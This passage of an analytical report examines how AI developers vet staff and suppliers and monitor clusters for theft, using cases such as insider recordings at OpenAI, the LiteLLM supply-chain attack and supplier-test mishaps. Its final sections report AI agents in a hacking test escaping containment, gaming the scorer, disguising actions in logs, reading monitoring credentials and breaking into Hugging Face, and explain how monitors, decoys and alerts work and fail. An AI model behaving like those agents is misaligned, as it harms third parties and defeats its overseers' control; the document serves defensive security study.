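Two controls worked. A specialised OpenAI team found the recorder during a sweep for listening devices, and the cameras helped to identify a suspect. But a sweep only finds devices that are in the room that day. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors claim Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If so, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

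Prosecutors say he uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, made AI-generated transcripts, and had pictures on his phone of a partnership document marked "confidential". OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in meetings, which could include research ideas and plans.

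It has since become less clear that the case involves espionage. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At that hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not prove theft, because engineers handle such material in their work. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

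Neither case tested the controls on weights. Both concern information that many employees can read or overhear, and no developer could require a second person's approval each time someone opens a document or walks past a meeting room.

### What OpenAI's staff could read

Five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in an investigation published by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They said much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, and the company did not regularly review the security of its internal tools. Some employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

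The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder would have needed a long time to find anything valuable. AI agents can now search that much code quickly, so a company can no longer count on that protection.

OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also said that it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

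Two break-ins support the employees' account of the risk. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This supports OpenAI's claim that it kept its most sensitive material elsewhere, but it also means that an intruder needed only one compromised account to read anything shared company-wide. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI said they had broken into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

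OpenAI says it stores the weights separately. Neither break-in contradicts this, but no outsider has publicly verified it. A developer could reasonably guard its weights closely and leave most code open to its engineers, who work faster when they can see and reuse each other's code. The employees' accounts suggest that OpenAI gave its staff access to too much of its research.

### Vetting staff and its limits

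Vetting is meant to reduce the chance that someone with access is dishonest. The SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the most valuable models and critical infrastructure. People at SenL-1 undergo baseline checks and occasional monitoring, and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators interview the employee and their references and verify the answers. The strictest obligations include limits on what someone can do after leaving the company. Only people at SenL-5 can enter the red zones without an escort. Two people must authorise critical operations on the models.

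Vetting and two-person approval strengthen each other. If *n* people have access, each with an independent chance *p* of being recruited, the chance of at least two recruits is roughly (*np*)²/2 when *np* is small. Halving *p* through vetting therefore halves the risk of a theft that needs one person, but cuts the risk of a theft that needs two to a quarter.

Checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who joined Google three years before his first upload. Later checks could have found more. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022, took part in investor meetings while still working for Google, and then founded his own company. McConnell recommends combining technical records with signs such as undisclosed businesses and travel that doesn't fit the job. A developer could require people with access to weights to report outside work, and compare their reported location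 with the places they log in from. These rules would also flag many people with innocent explanations, so the developer should talk to an employee before suspending them.

Private employers can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. In the United States, a 1988 federal law bars most of them from screening applicants with lie detectors, and they need a person's written permission to buy a background report on them. They can't search intelligence files or grant a security clearance, which the government normally gives only to people who need it for classified work. The SL5 standard describes its five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, and leaves open whether companies will need the government's help to counter the most capable states.

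US law makes it risky for an employer to respond to the Ding and Alfozan cases by keeping foreign nationals away from AI models. The law prohibits discrimination by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that require a security clearance. It also generally bars employers from preferring citizens to refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

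Excluding employees by nationality is also worse security than limiting access. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees come from a country whose government is more likely to recruit them, so that each has a 0.5 percent chance of being recruited in a year instead of 0.1 percent.

| Policy | People with access | Chance of at least one recruit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps access | 1,000 | 84 percent |
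| The developer excludes all 200 | 800 | 55 percent |
| Only people who need access get it, with the same mix of nationalities | 50 | 9 percent |

The exclusion policy would punish 200 people, about 199 of whom would have done nothing wrong in a given year, and the developer would still be more likely than not to have an insider threat. The policy also would not reduce the risk from citizens with debts, grievances or plans to start their own company.

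Suspicion can do lasting damage to research. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent after a series of federal prosecutions aimed at Chinese espionage. About 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and findings about university researchers may not apply to employees of AI companies. Still, AI developers compete for many of the same people, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a relatively open research culture partly to attract them. Intensive monitoring may also make staff less willing to report a mistake or object to a risky project. A developer can limit this damage by reserving its strictest vetting for the small group who can reach the weights or change the access rules, and by telling everyone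 else plainly what it monitors.

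## Whether suppliers, contractors and partners can be vetted well enough

A developer chooses its own employees and can watch how they use its systems. It has much less control over people at the companies it depends on, such as chip makers, cloud providers, software publishers, firms that prepare training data, outside testers and customers who receive a model early. It knows these companies mostly through documents and meetings, yet a mistake by any of them may let an attacker in. Vetting is an attempt to identify in advance which of them are likely to make such a mistake or deliberately betray the developer.

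### From a list of suppliers to a plan for their failure

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), better known as NIST SP 800-161, sets out the US government's general method for managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains. It starts from the problem that buyers see little of how suppliers make and run their products. Its example scenarios include a supplier under a foreign government's control, counterfeit equipment, malicious code, and flawed components that a supplier has reused.

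Vetting begins with a list of suppliers, ranked by how much harm each could do if an attacker controlled it. Ranking them by spending would be misleading, because an electricity company would come near the top and a free software library wouldn't appear at all, even if it ran on every server. A firm hired to test how well an unreleased model can hack would rank high, because it would work with the model before the public safeguards are in place.

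The developer then asks for evidence of the firm's security and writes the firm's duties into a contract. NIST's guidance, reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-161 R1* (2026), recommends rules on access to buildings and computer systems, which the supplier must pass on to its subcontractors. Contractors' accounts must end when the contract does, and only vetted contractors may hold privileged accounts. The contract can also limit remote access to certain hours or places. These terms matter because a developer can monitor its own machines continuously but can learn about a supplier's machines only what the contract entitles it to know.

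Before the work starts, the developer should test what the firm delivers. If the firm promises a test environment with no internet connection, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from it. The developer should also limit what the firm can reach, for example by letting it query the model without giving it the weights.

The last task is to plan for the supplier's failure by listing the credentials to cancel, the people to call and another supplier that could take over. The plan is worth rehearsing because the developer may discover that it can't disconnect the supplier without stopping its own product.

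### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Suppliers often offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as proof of their security. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside body found that the company met an international standard for managing information security. In both cases, the supplier largely decides which parts of its business the auditors examine.

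| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Which controls the supplier claims to have | False or outdated answers |
| SOC 2 report | Results of an auditor's checks, including failures | Systems outside the agreed scope |
| ISO 27001 certificate | An organised process for managing security | A badly configured machine |
| On-site audit | Unlocked doors, shared accounts, rules that staff ignore | Habits that return when the auditor leaves |
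| Penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in | Flaws that skilled people can find in the time allowed | Flaws they overlook or that appear later |
| Signed software with a parts list | Who released the software, whether anyone has altered it since, and what it contains | Malicious code released from the publisher's own account |
| Firmware attestation | Whether a machine runs the approved firmware | Flaws in the approved firmware, and added circuits |
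| Physical inspection | Extra or altered parts in the machines examined | Every machine that nobody examined |

An attack in March 2026 showed how little a certificate may reveal about a particular product. Developers download LiteLLM, a software library for sending requests to many companies' models, over 95 million times a month. According to TechInformed, attackers used a maintainer's account on 24 March to publish two malicious versions, which stole passwords and keys, including credentials for cloud accounts. Breached.Company, a security news site, reports that LiteLLM's homepage displayed badges for SOC 2 Type I and ISO 27001 at the time.

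LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve, a start-up that promised to speed up certification with AI. Strike Graph, which also sells compliance services, says Delve was already involved in a scandal by then. Even honest auditors might not have prevented the attack, because a Type I report doesn't cover whether controls keep working and neither document covers each new release.

LiteLLM thought the attack had probably begun with Trivy, a free security scanner it used when preparing its releases. One of the companies affected was Mercor. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor also works with Anthropic. An AI developer that wanted to prevent this by vetting would have had to look three steps down its supply chain, past Mercor and LiteLLM to Trivy. Contract terms passed from one company to the next don't extend to free software,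 because its developers have usually signed no contract.

Signatures can help if they link a package to its source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the LiteLLM attack as one in which the published package didn't match the public code. An ordinary signature might not have revealed the mismatch, because an attacker who controls a publisher's account may be able to sign with it. A signed record of which source code and build machine produced the package would be harder to forge, but it would help only if customers checked it.

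A software bill of materials, or list of a program's components, is mainly useful once a compromise is known. It lets a company find every machine with the compromised version within minutes, but it doesn't show that the version is compromised. Engineers discovered the LiteLLM malware partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug in the malware launched endless copies of a process and crashed the machines it infected.

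A company that waits a week before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious versions. But waiting delays fixes for known flaws, which attackers now exploit sooner. A sensible rule would be to delay ordinary updates and install urgent security fixes after a quick review, although an attacker could then try to disguise malware as an urgent fix.

Penetration tests go out of date too. In August 2025 the security firm Schellman spent two weeks testing Discourse, the forum software that OpenAI uses for its user community. The testers read the public source code and examined several ways of signing in. Schellman's *Penetration Test Report* (2025) lists one moderate and one low-risk flaw, both of which Discourse had fixed by September. The testers warned that their results applied only to the time of the test.

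Eleven months later, the researchers at Hacktron used Discourse to get into the accounts of OpenAI users, including some employees. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find flaws in the software but couldn't exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the team used it to get in the next day. The whole attack took less than three days, and one researcher estimated it would have taken him two to three months without AI.

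Schellman's skilled testers may have missed the flaw, or it may have been introduced after they tested Discourse. In either case, a buyer relying on their report would have known only how well Discourse resisted the tools available in 2025. Important suppliers probably need to be retested whenever a much better hacking model appears, but few buyers can insist on this.

### Inspecting chips, servers and firmware

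Hardware is harder to check than software because the buyer can't read its source code or compare files. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports Lava Labs' ranking of ten risks to AI data centres, which puts tampering with firmware or hardware first and gaps in certification eighth. The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. Lava Labs ranked the risks mainly by severity, and gave the top places to problems that lie below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster.

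An inspector can photograph or X-ray a circuit board and compare it with one the developer trusts, which may reveal an added component. Checking the circuits inside a chip is much harder. The inspector has to remove the casing and image the chip layer by layer, which destroys the chip, so most chips in a delivery have to go uninspected.

The value of inspecting a random sample depends on how many machines the attacker has altered. If an inspector examines 500 of 10,000 servers and would recognise any tampering, the chance of catching an attacker who altered 50 of the 10,000 is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but the chance of catching one who altered a single server is only 5 percent. Sampling therefore protects well against factory tampering that affects many machines, but poorly against a spy who intercepts one crate. A single altered server may be enough to steal a model if it later holds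 a full copy.

Provenance records cover some of what sampling misses. A developer can record each part's serial number, seal and track the crates, and refuse any that arrive late or with broken seals. It can also hide which machines are meant for its most sensitive cluster until they arrive. These measures make it harder to tamper with a chosen server in transit, but they don't help if the manufacturer's own staff made the change, because the records would show nothing wrong.

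Firmware is the most practical part to check. The developer can install a fresh copy when the hardware arrives. It can then detect later changes through attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of what it is running. But the developer still has to trust the manufacturer that wrote the firmware and built the component that signs the proof. These checks can also miss a malicious circuit, because a chip containing one could still run the approved firmware.

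### The connection that Irregular left open

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests with the security start-up Irregular. Few suppliers had better credentials than Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, and the company, then called Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic on the design for confidential inference.

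The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine in a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the test machines connected. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment, unlike OpenAI's agents, which did so before they attacked Hugging Face.

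One fictional company happened to share its name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service.

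Irregular later confirmed that the cases at all four developers had the same cause. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats them largely as a failure to manage one supplier rather than as four separate losses of control. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. More paperwork could have settled what each side expected, but it would not have revealed the open connection, because both Anthropic and Irregular believed the machines were isolated.

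Testing the connections beforehand would probably have revealed the fault. Anthropic lists this check and live monitoring of the test logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It found the problem in late July, about three months after the earliest incident, by searching 141,006 past test runs, and then told Irregular. A contract that requires prompt notification is not enough by itself, because a supplier can't report a fault it doesn't know about.

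Anthropic had run the tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. This protected Anthropic but not the companies its models attacked. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Limits on a supplier therefore also have to cover what its systems can reach in the outside world.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that, as an immediate remedy, Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way of containing them. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since a capable attacker would normally be online.

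Irregular's public explanation shows why developers shouldn't depend on a supplier's account of its own failure. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company gave no total number of incidents, set no dates for its improvements and named nobody responsible for them. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, gave the number and timing of incidents during its own tests, named the models involved, and committed to an independent review. A developer can require the same disclosures in a supplier's contract, and the right to inspect logs.

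Meta faced questions about its own controls even though it had hired a supplier. In a letter about the case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection of unusual activity were adequate, and asked how Meta authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

### Partners who receive the weights

The two best-known leaks of model weights came through people the developers had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for research, and offered the weights to academics and others who applied. About a week later, a file-sharing link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, apparently from someone with approved access. Meta could check who applicants were and where they worked, but not what they would do with the files. Every approved applicant received a copy of the weights, so each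 approval added another person who could leak them.

The second leak, in January 2024, involved the French developer Mistral. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which may help a developer trace a leak but can't undo it. Vetting the customer as a company would have revealed little about this employee.

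Both developers could have kept the weights on their own servers and let partners send requests. That would have made a leak of this kind impossible, but it would also have defeated much of Meta's purpose, because researchers wanted to examine and modify the model. When a partner needs to run a model in its own building, confidential computing can hide the weights from most of its staff. The protection is weaker than in a cloud data centre, because the partner's technicians can open the server and take their time. If a model's leak would do serious harm, it is safer to let the partner's researchers work with the weights through a copy-resistant interface than to send them the weights.

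### Whether better evidence or narrower access reduces the harm

Some evidence about a company's security predicts breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) trained software on reports of past incidents and 258 measurements of problems such as badly configured servers and spam from a company's network, all of which an outsider could make without the company's help. The software flagged about 90 percent of the organisations that later had an incident and about 10 percent of those that didn't.

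These results are of limited use for choosing suppliers. Suppose a developer has 200 suppliers, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year. The method would flag about 23, and only about four of those would have a breach. The developer could examine the 23 more closely, but it couldn't reasonably drop them all. The study is also old and didn't measure targeted attacks by states.

Comparable studies of SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are hard to find, and the insurance figures for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme can't separate its effect from the habits of the firms that join it. Audits may still help indirectly, because a supplier may fix problems before the auditor arrives.

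The incidents provide clearer evidence for limiting what suppliers can access. In November 2025 attackers broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for software developers. CPO Magazine reports that the breach began with fraudulent text messages. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attackers took names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, keys or conversations with its models. The harm was limited because Mixpanel held little sensitive data, although criminals could use the names and email addresses to write more convincing phishing messages.

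Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI stopped using the company, promised wider security reviews of its suppliers and said it was raising its requirements for all of them. Eight months later, Hacktron got in through Discourse. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the reviews covered Discourse or prevented other breaches, so Hacktron's entry is weak evidence that they failed. Afterwards, OpenAI revoked the affected sign-in tokens, the digital passes that the forum received when users logged in with their OpenAI accounts, and reduced what new ones permitted. The old tokens had evidently given the forum more power over those accounts than it needed.

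Narrowing access also makes vetting more valuable. The table shows the chance that at least one supplier with sensitive access has a breach. It continues the example of 200 suppliers and assumes, for illustration, that good vetting halves each one's yearly chance of a breach.

| Suppliers with sensitive access | Without good vetting (2 percent each) | With good vetting (1 percent each) |
|---|---|---|
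| 200 | 98 percent | 87 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent | 10 percent |

If 200 suppliers have sensitive access, the developer is almost certain to suffer a breach through at least one of them, even after vetting. The same vetting nearly halves the risk if only ten have access, and the developer can examine each one properly. This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but an attack on shared software such as LiteLLM can hit many suppliers on the same day.

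Limiting access helps least with the suppliers that could do the most harm. A website-analytics firm can work with a few harmless details, but a chip has to process the weights, and a compute provider has to control its own buildings. The developer can depend less on some suppliers by combining products from different makers, as the SL5 standard does with encryption devices, but running each calculation on two brands of chip would roughly double its costs. It therefore has to rely on evidence that its chip and compute suppliers are trustworthy, even though such evidence is hardest to obtain for them.

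A developer also has less bargaining power over these suppliers than over a small software firm, which it can tell to accept an audit or lose the contract. Advanced chips are scarce, and SecurityWeek reports that some new data centres choose processors with weaker isolation because of the shortage. Such a buyer is unlikely to reject a shipment because the manufacturer won't allow a factory inspection. The largest developers, which order chips and buildings years ahead, have the best chance of negotiating inspection rights before they sign contracts. Smaller ones will probably have to accept whatever evidence the supplier offers to everyone.

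## Whether monitoring detects theft and misuse in time

Even if a developer chooses its staff and suppliers carefully, some people with access may be dishonest or careless, or an intruder may be using their accounts. Monitoring means recording what people and programs do in a cluster and looking for signs of theft or misuse. It prevents a theft only if somebody recognises the signs and acts before the thief finishes, which may mean within minutes.

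### From a record to an alert

Five kinds of record matter most in an AI cluster:

- logins, including where each one came from and which credential it used
- reads of weight files, including how much of each file an account read
- network flows, which show which machines exchanged data and how much, but usually not the content
- jobs, meaning which programs ran on which chips and who started them
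- administrator commands, such as changes to permissions, firmware or backups

The records are more useful when combined. A researcher who reads a checkpoint may be doing her job. If her account logged in from a new country an hour earlier, and her machine then starts sending gigabytes to an outside address, theft is much more likely. Job records help catch people who steal computing time, because an operator can look for chips that draw full power while no approved job is running on them.

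Software gathers the records in one place and turns some of them into alerts. It can apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert whenever someone deletes a log. Elastic, a company that sells security software, recommends rules that flag suspicious outcomes, such as reads of stored credentials or connections to unusual destinations, even when an approved program is responsible. The software can also learn a statistical baseline of normal behaviour and flag departures from it. If an account reads an average of 20 gigabytes of weights a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day on which it reads 100 gigabytes is 16 standard deviations above average. But a thief who took an extra 5 gigabytes a day would stay within the normal range and have a terabyte after 200 days.

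The alert goes to an on-call responder, who can dismiss it, investigate it or stop the activity. A responder without clear authority to stop a training run will probably look for a manager first.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a cluster produces 10 million events a day, one of which belongs to a theft. The monitoring software catches a malicious event 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless ones. It will still raise about 1,000 false alarms that day, so the chance that any given alert is real is

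0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly change this, because almost all the alerts come from harmless events. Assuming a malicious event that day is also generous. If there were only one a year, the developer would get about 365,000 false alarms for each malicious event.

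Real attacks usually take many steps, which gives defenders more chances to detect them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's estimate that it recovered about 17,600 actions that its attackers took over four and a half days. Even if monitoring software had only a one in 1,000 chance of flagging each action, an attack of that size would set off about 18 alerts. In the example cluster, those would be mixed with about 4,500 false alerts, and responders would have to notice that the 18 belonged to the same attack.

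Correlation, which means combining signals about the same account or machine, reduces false alarms. If 10,000 machines each have three sensors, and each sensor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day, checking every alarm means checking about 300 false ones a day. If the system calls a responder only when all three sensors on one machine go off on the same day, it raises a false alarm about once every 100 days. But it also misses more attacks. If each sensor catches 90 percent of intrusions, all three catch only 73 percent. These figures assume the sensors are independent, and in practice they aren't fully, because one faulty software update can set off all three on thousands of machines.

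### Making a theft stand out

A developer can also reduce the number of events that need checking. The table uses the same 0.01 percent false-alarm rate and assumes that people and programs read each stored copy of the weights 100 times a day.

| What the software watches | Events a day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cluster | 10 million | 1,000 a day |
| Reads of weights stored in 20 places | 2,000 | One every 5 days |
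| Reads of weights stored in 2 places | 200 | One every 50 days |

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent may be too optimistic for researchers, whose work changes from week to week. But with two copies of a model, even a rate of 1 percent would produce only two false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate properly. A company that loads its models onto thousands of customer-facing servers will have far more reads to check.

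Restricting what a system may do lowers the false-alarm rate. If only a few signed programs may run in an enclave that holds model weights, any other program is suspicious, and the monitoring software doesn't have to estimate what is normal. Inference verification applies the same idea to a model's answers. An ordinary research cluster has no short list of permitted programs, because hundreds of engineers try new things there every day.

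Decoys are files or credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A developer could create a file that looks like a checkpoint of its next model and raise an alert whenever someone opens it. If a thief finds 25 equally plausible files, five of them decoys, and opens five at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is about 71 percent. An insider who knows where the real weights are would avoid the decoys, so only a few people should know which files are fake. Backup software and curious employees can also trigger alerts, although engineers can find and exclude most of the harmless programs.

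Even a correct alert may come too late if a person has to respond to it. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can carry out 4.5 terabytes in the hour it might take to call a responder and reach a decision. An egress limit of one megabyte per second would cut that to 3.6 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. Where the developer can't impose such a limit, the system has to block the transfer before anyone investigates.

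Automatic blocking is practical only where false alarms are rare, since nobody could work in a cluster that cut off 1,000 harmless activities a day. A saboteur could also stop a training run by deliberately setting off alarms. A developer can reduce both problems by suspending a single credential or outgoing transfer instead of shutting down the cluster. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes decoys (SC-26) and automated responses to suspicious events (SI-4(7)), but even its high baseline requires neither.

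### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models with tools for running programs. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

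OpenAI's technical report found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and exchanged messages through a shared server meant to supply them with software. Hugging Face believed the agents broke in to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test scored their answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

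The table combines OpenAI's account with the two companies' public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
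| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator rights, and rebuilt the server. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no detection until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
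| 19 July | Took administrator rights in part of OpenAI's cloud | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same attackers |

OpenAI's tools produced useful alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. In June the responders traced the activity to the right test and discovered the improvised message board. They may have found the alert easy to explain because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. In July they found and repaired a serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have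 led to an earlier response.

Better detection software would therefore not have been enough. The 99 percent in the earlier example is only the chance that the software raises an alert. If responders dismiss half the real alerts as harmless, the developer's effective detection rate falls to about 50 percent.

The first confirmed exposure of confidential data from Hugging Face's production machines came early on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut off their network access. By then they had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also obtained administrator rights in several groups of machines, less than 13 hours after first running their own code there.

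Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and combine related ones. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company admitted in a later report that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but that nobody had combined them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be right if the system connected the signals only after the agents were well inside Hugging Face's systems.

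OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attackers a week after the attack ended, and 11 days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attackers had used them, and it had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers while investigating. The companies identified the attackers by comparing this evidence, which neither had recognised alone.

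OpenAI's response on 19 July is a rare public record of how long a developer took to act on an alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, on a Sunday, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained control of more machines. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the sensors, so a developer should store the credentials separately from the systems being monitored.

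### What the logs could and couldn't show

A company that keeps every log may still be unable to tell what a thief took. Hugging Face's own logs contained much of the attack's traffic, but in encoded form, and noze reports that a simple search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The company could reconstruct the attack in detail partly because the agents had left records on an outside machine they used as a base, and it retrieved some of these while stopping the intrusion.

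Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and to over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. They estimated that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made some of their actions look like different ones, on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two findings may concern different records, but it is still safest to collect logs outside the agents' environment, on machines they can't write to.

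Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, work that it said would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack material. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

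AI could also reduce the number of false alarms that people have to check. If a model dismissed 99 percent of the 1,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example, only ten a day would remain. If it kept 95 percent of the real alerts, the overall detection rate would fall from 99 to 94 percent, which seems a good exchange. But Wijk and colleagues describe the AI agents they used to help analyse transcripts as often unreliable, and an attacker may be able to put text in the logs that misleads the model. A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the alerts that the model dismisses.

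### AI agents as users to monitor

Baselines work best for users with stable habits. An employee usually works at certain hours, from a few places, and can type only so fast. AI agents work all night and may do a different task every hour. The agents in Hugging Face's timeline took 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds over 24 hours. That rate would be an obvious anomaly for a person but could be normal for a program.

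SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human. This works for an account that normally runs the same backup every night, but less well for an AI coding agent, which is meant to work that way. Decoys also become less reliable if legitimate agents open every file they find while exploring a system. But an agent that reads everything is also more likely to reveal itself when it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. A decoy among the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read would very probably have set off an alarm.

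Monitoring is harder when agents share credentials. OpenAI had given many of its research programs the same credential for the software server, so no one could tell which program had used it from a record showing only that credential. A developer can instead give each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to one task and to the person who started it. Monitoring software can then compare the agent's behaviour with what the task requires. An agent working on a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't need to create administrator accounts, however unusual or varied its past work has been.

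An agent also leaves evidence that people don't, because it writes out much of its reasoning before it acts. OpenAI found that its models wrote quite openly about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer. Before the incident, OpenAI had used other models to read such reasoning mainly in its internal coding tools, and less in research. It is now extending this monitoring to training runs and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover every activity in which a model can use tools. The monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend, and it doesn't help with a human thief.

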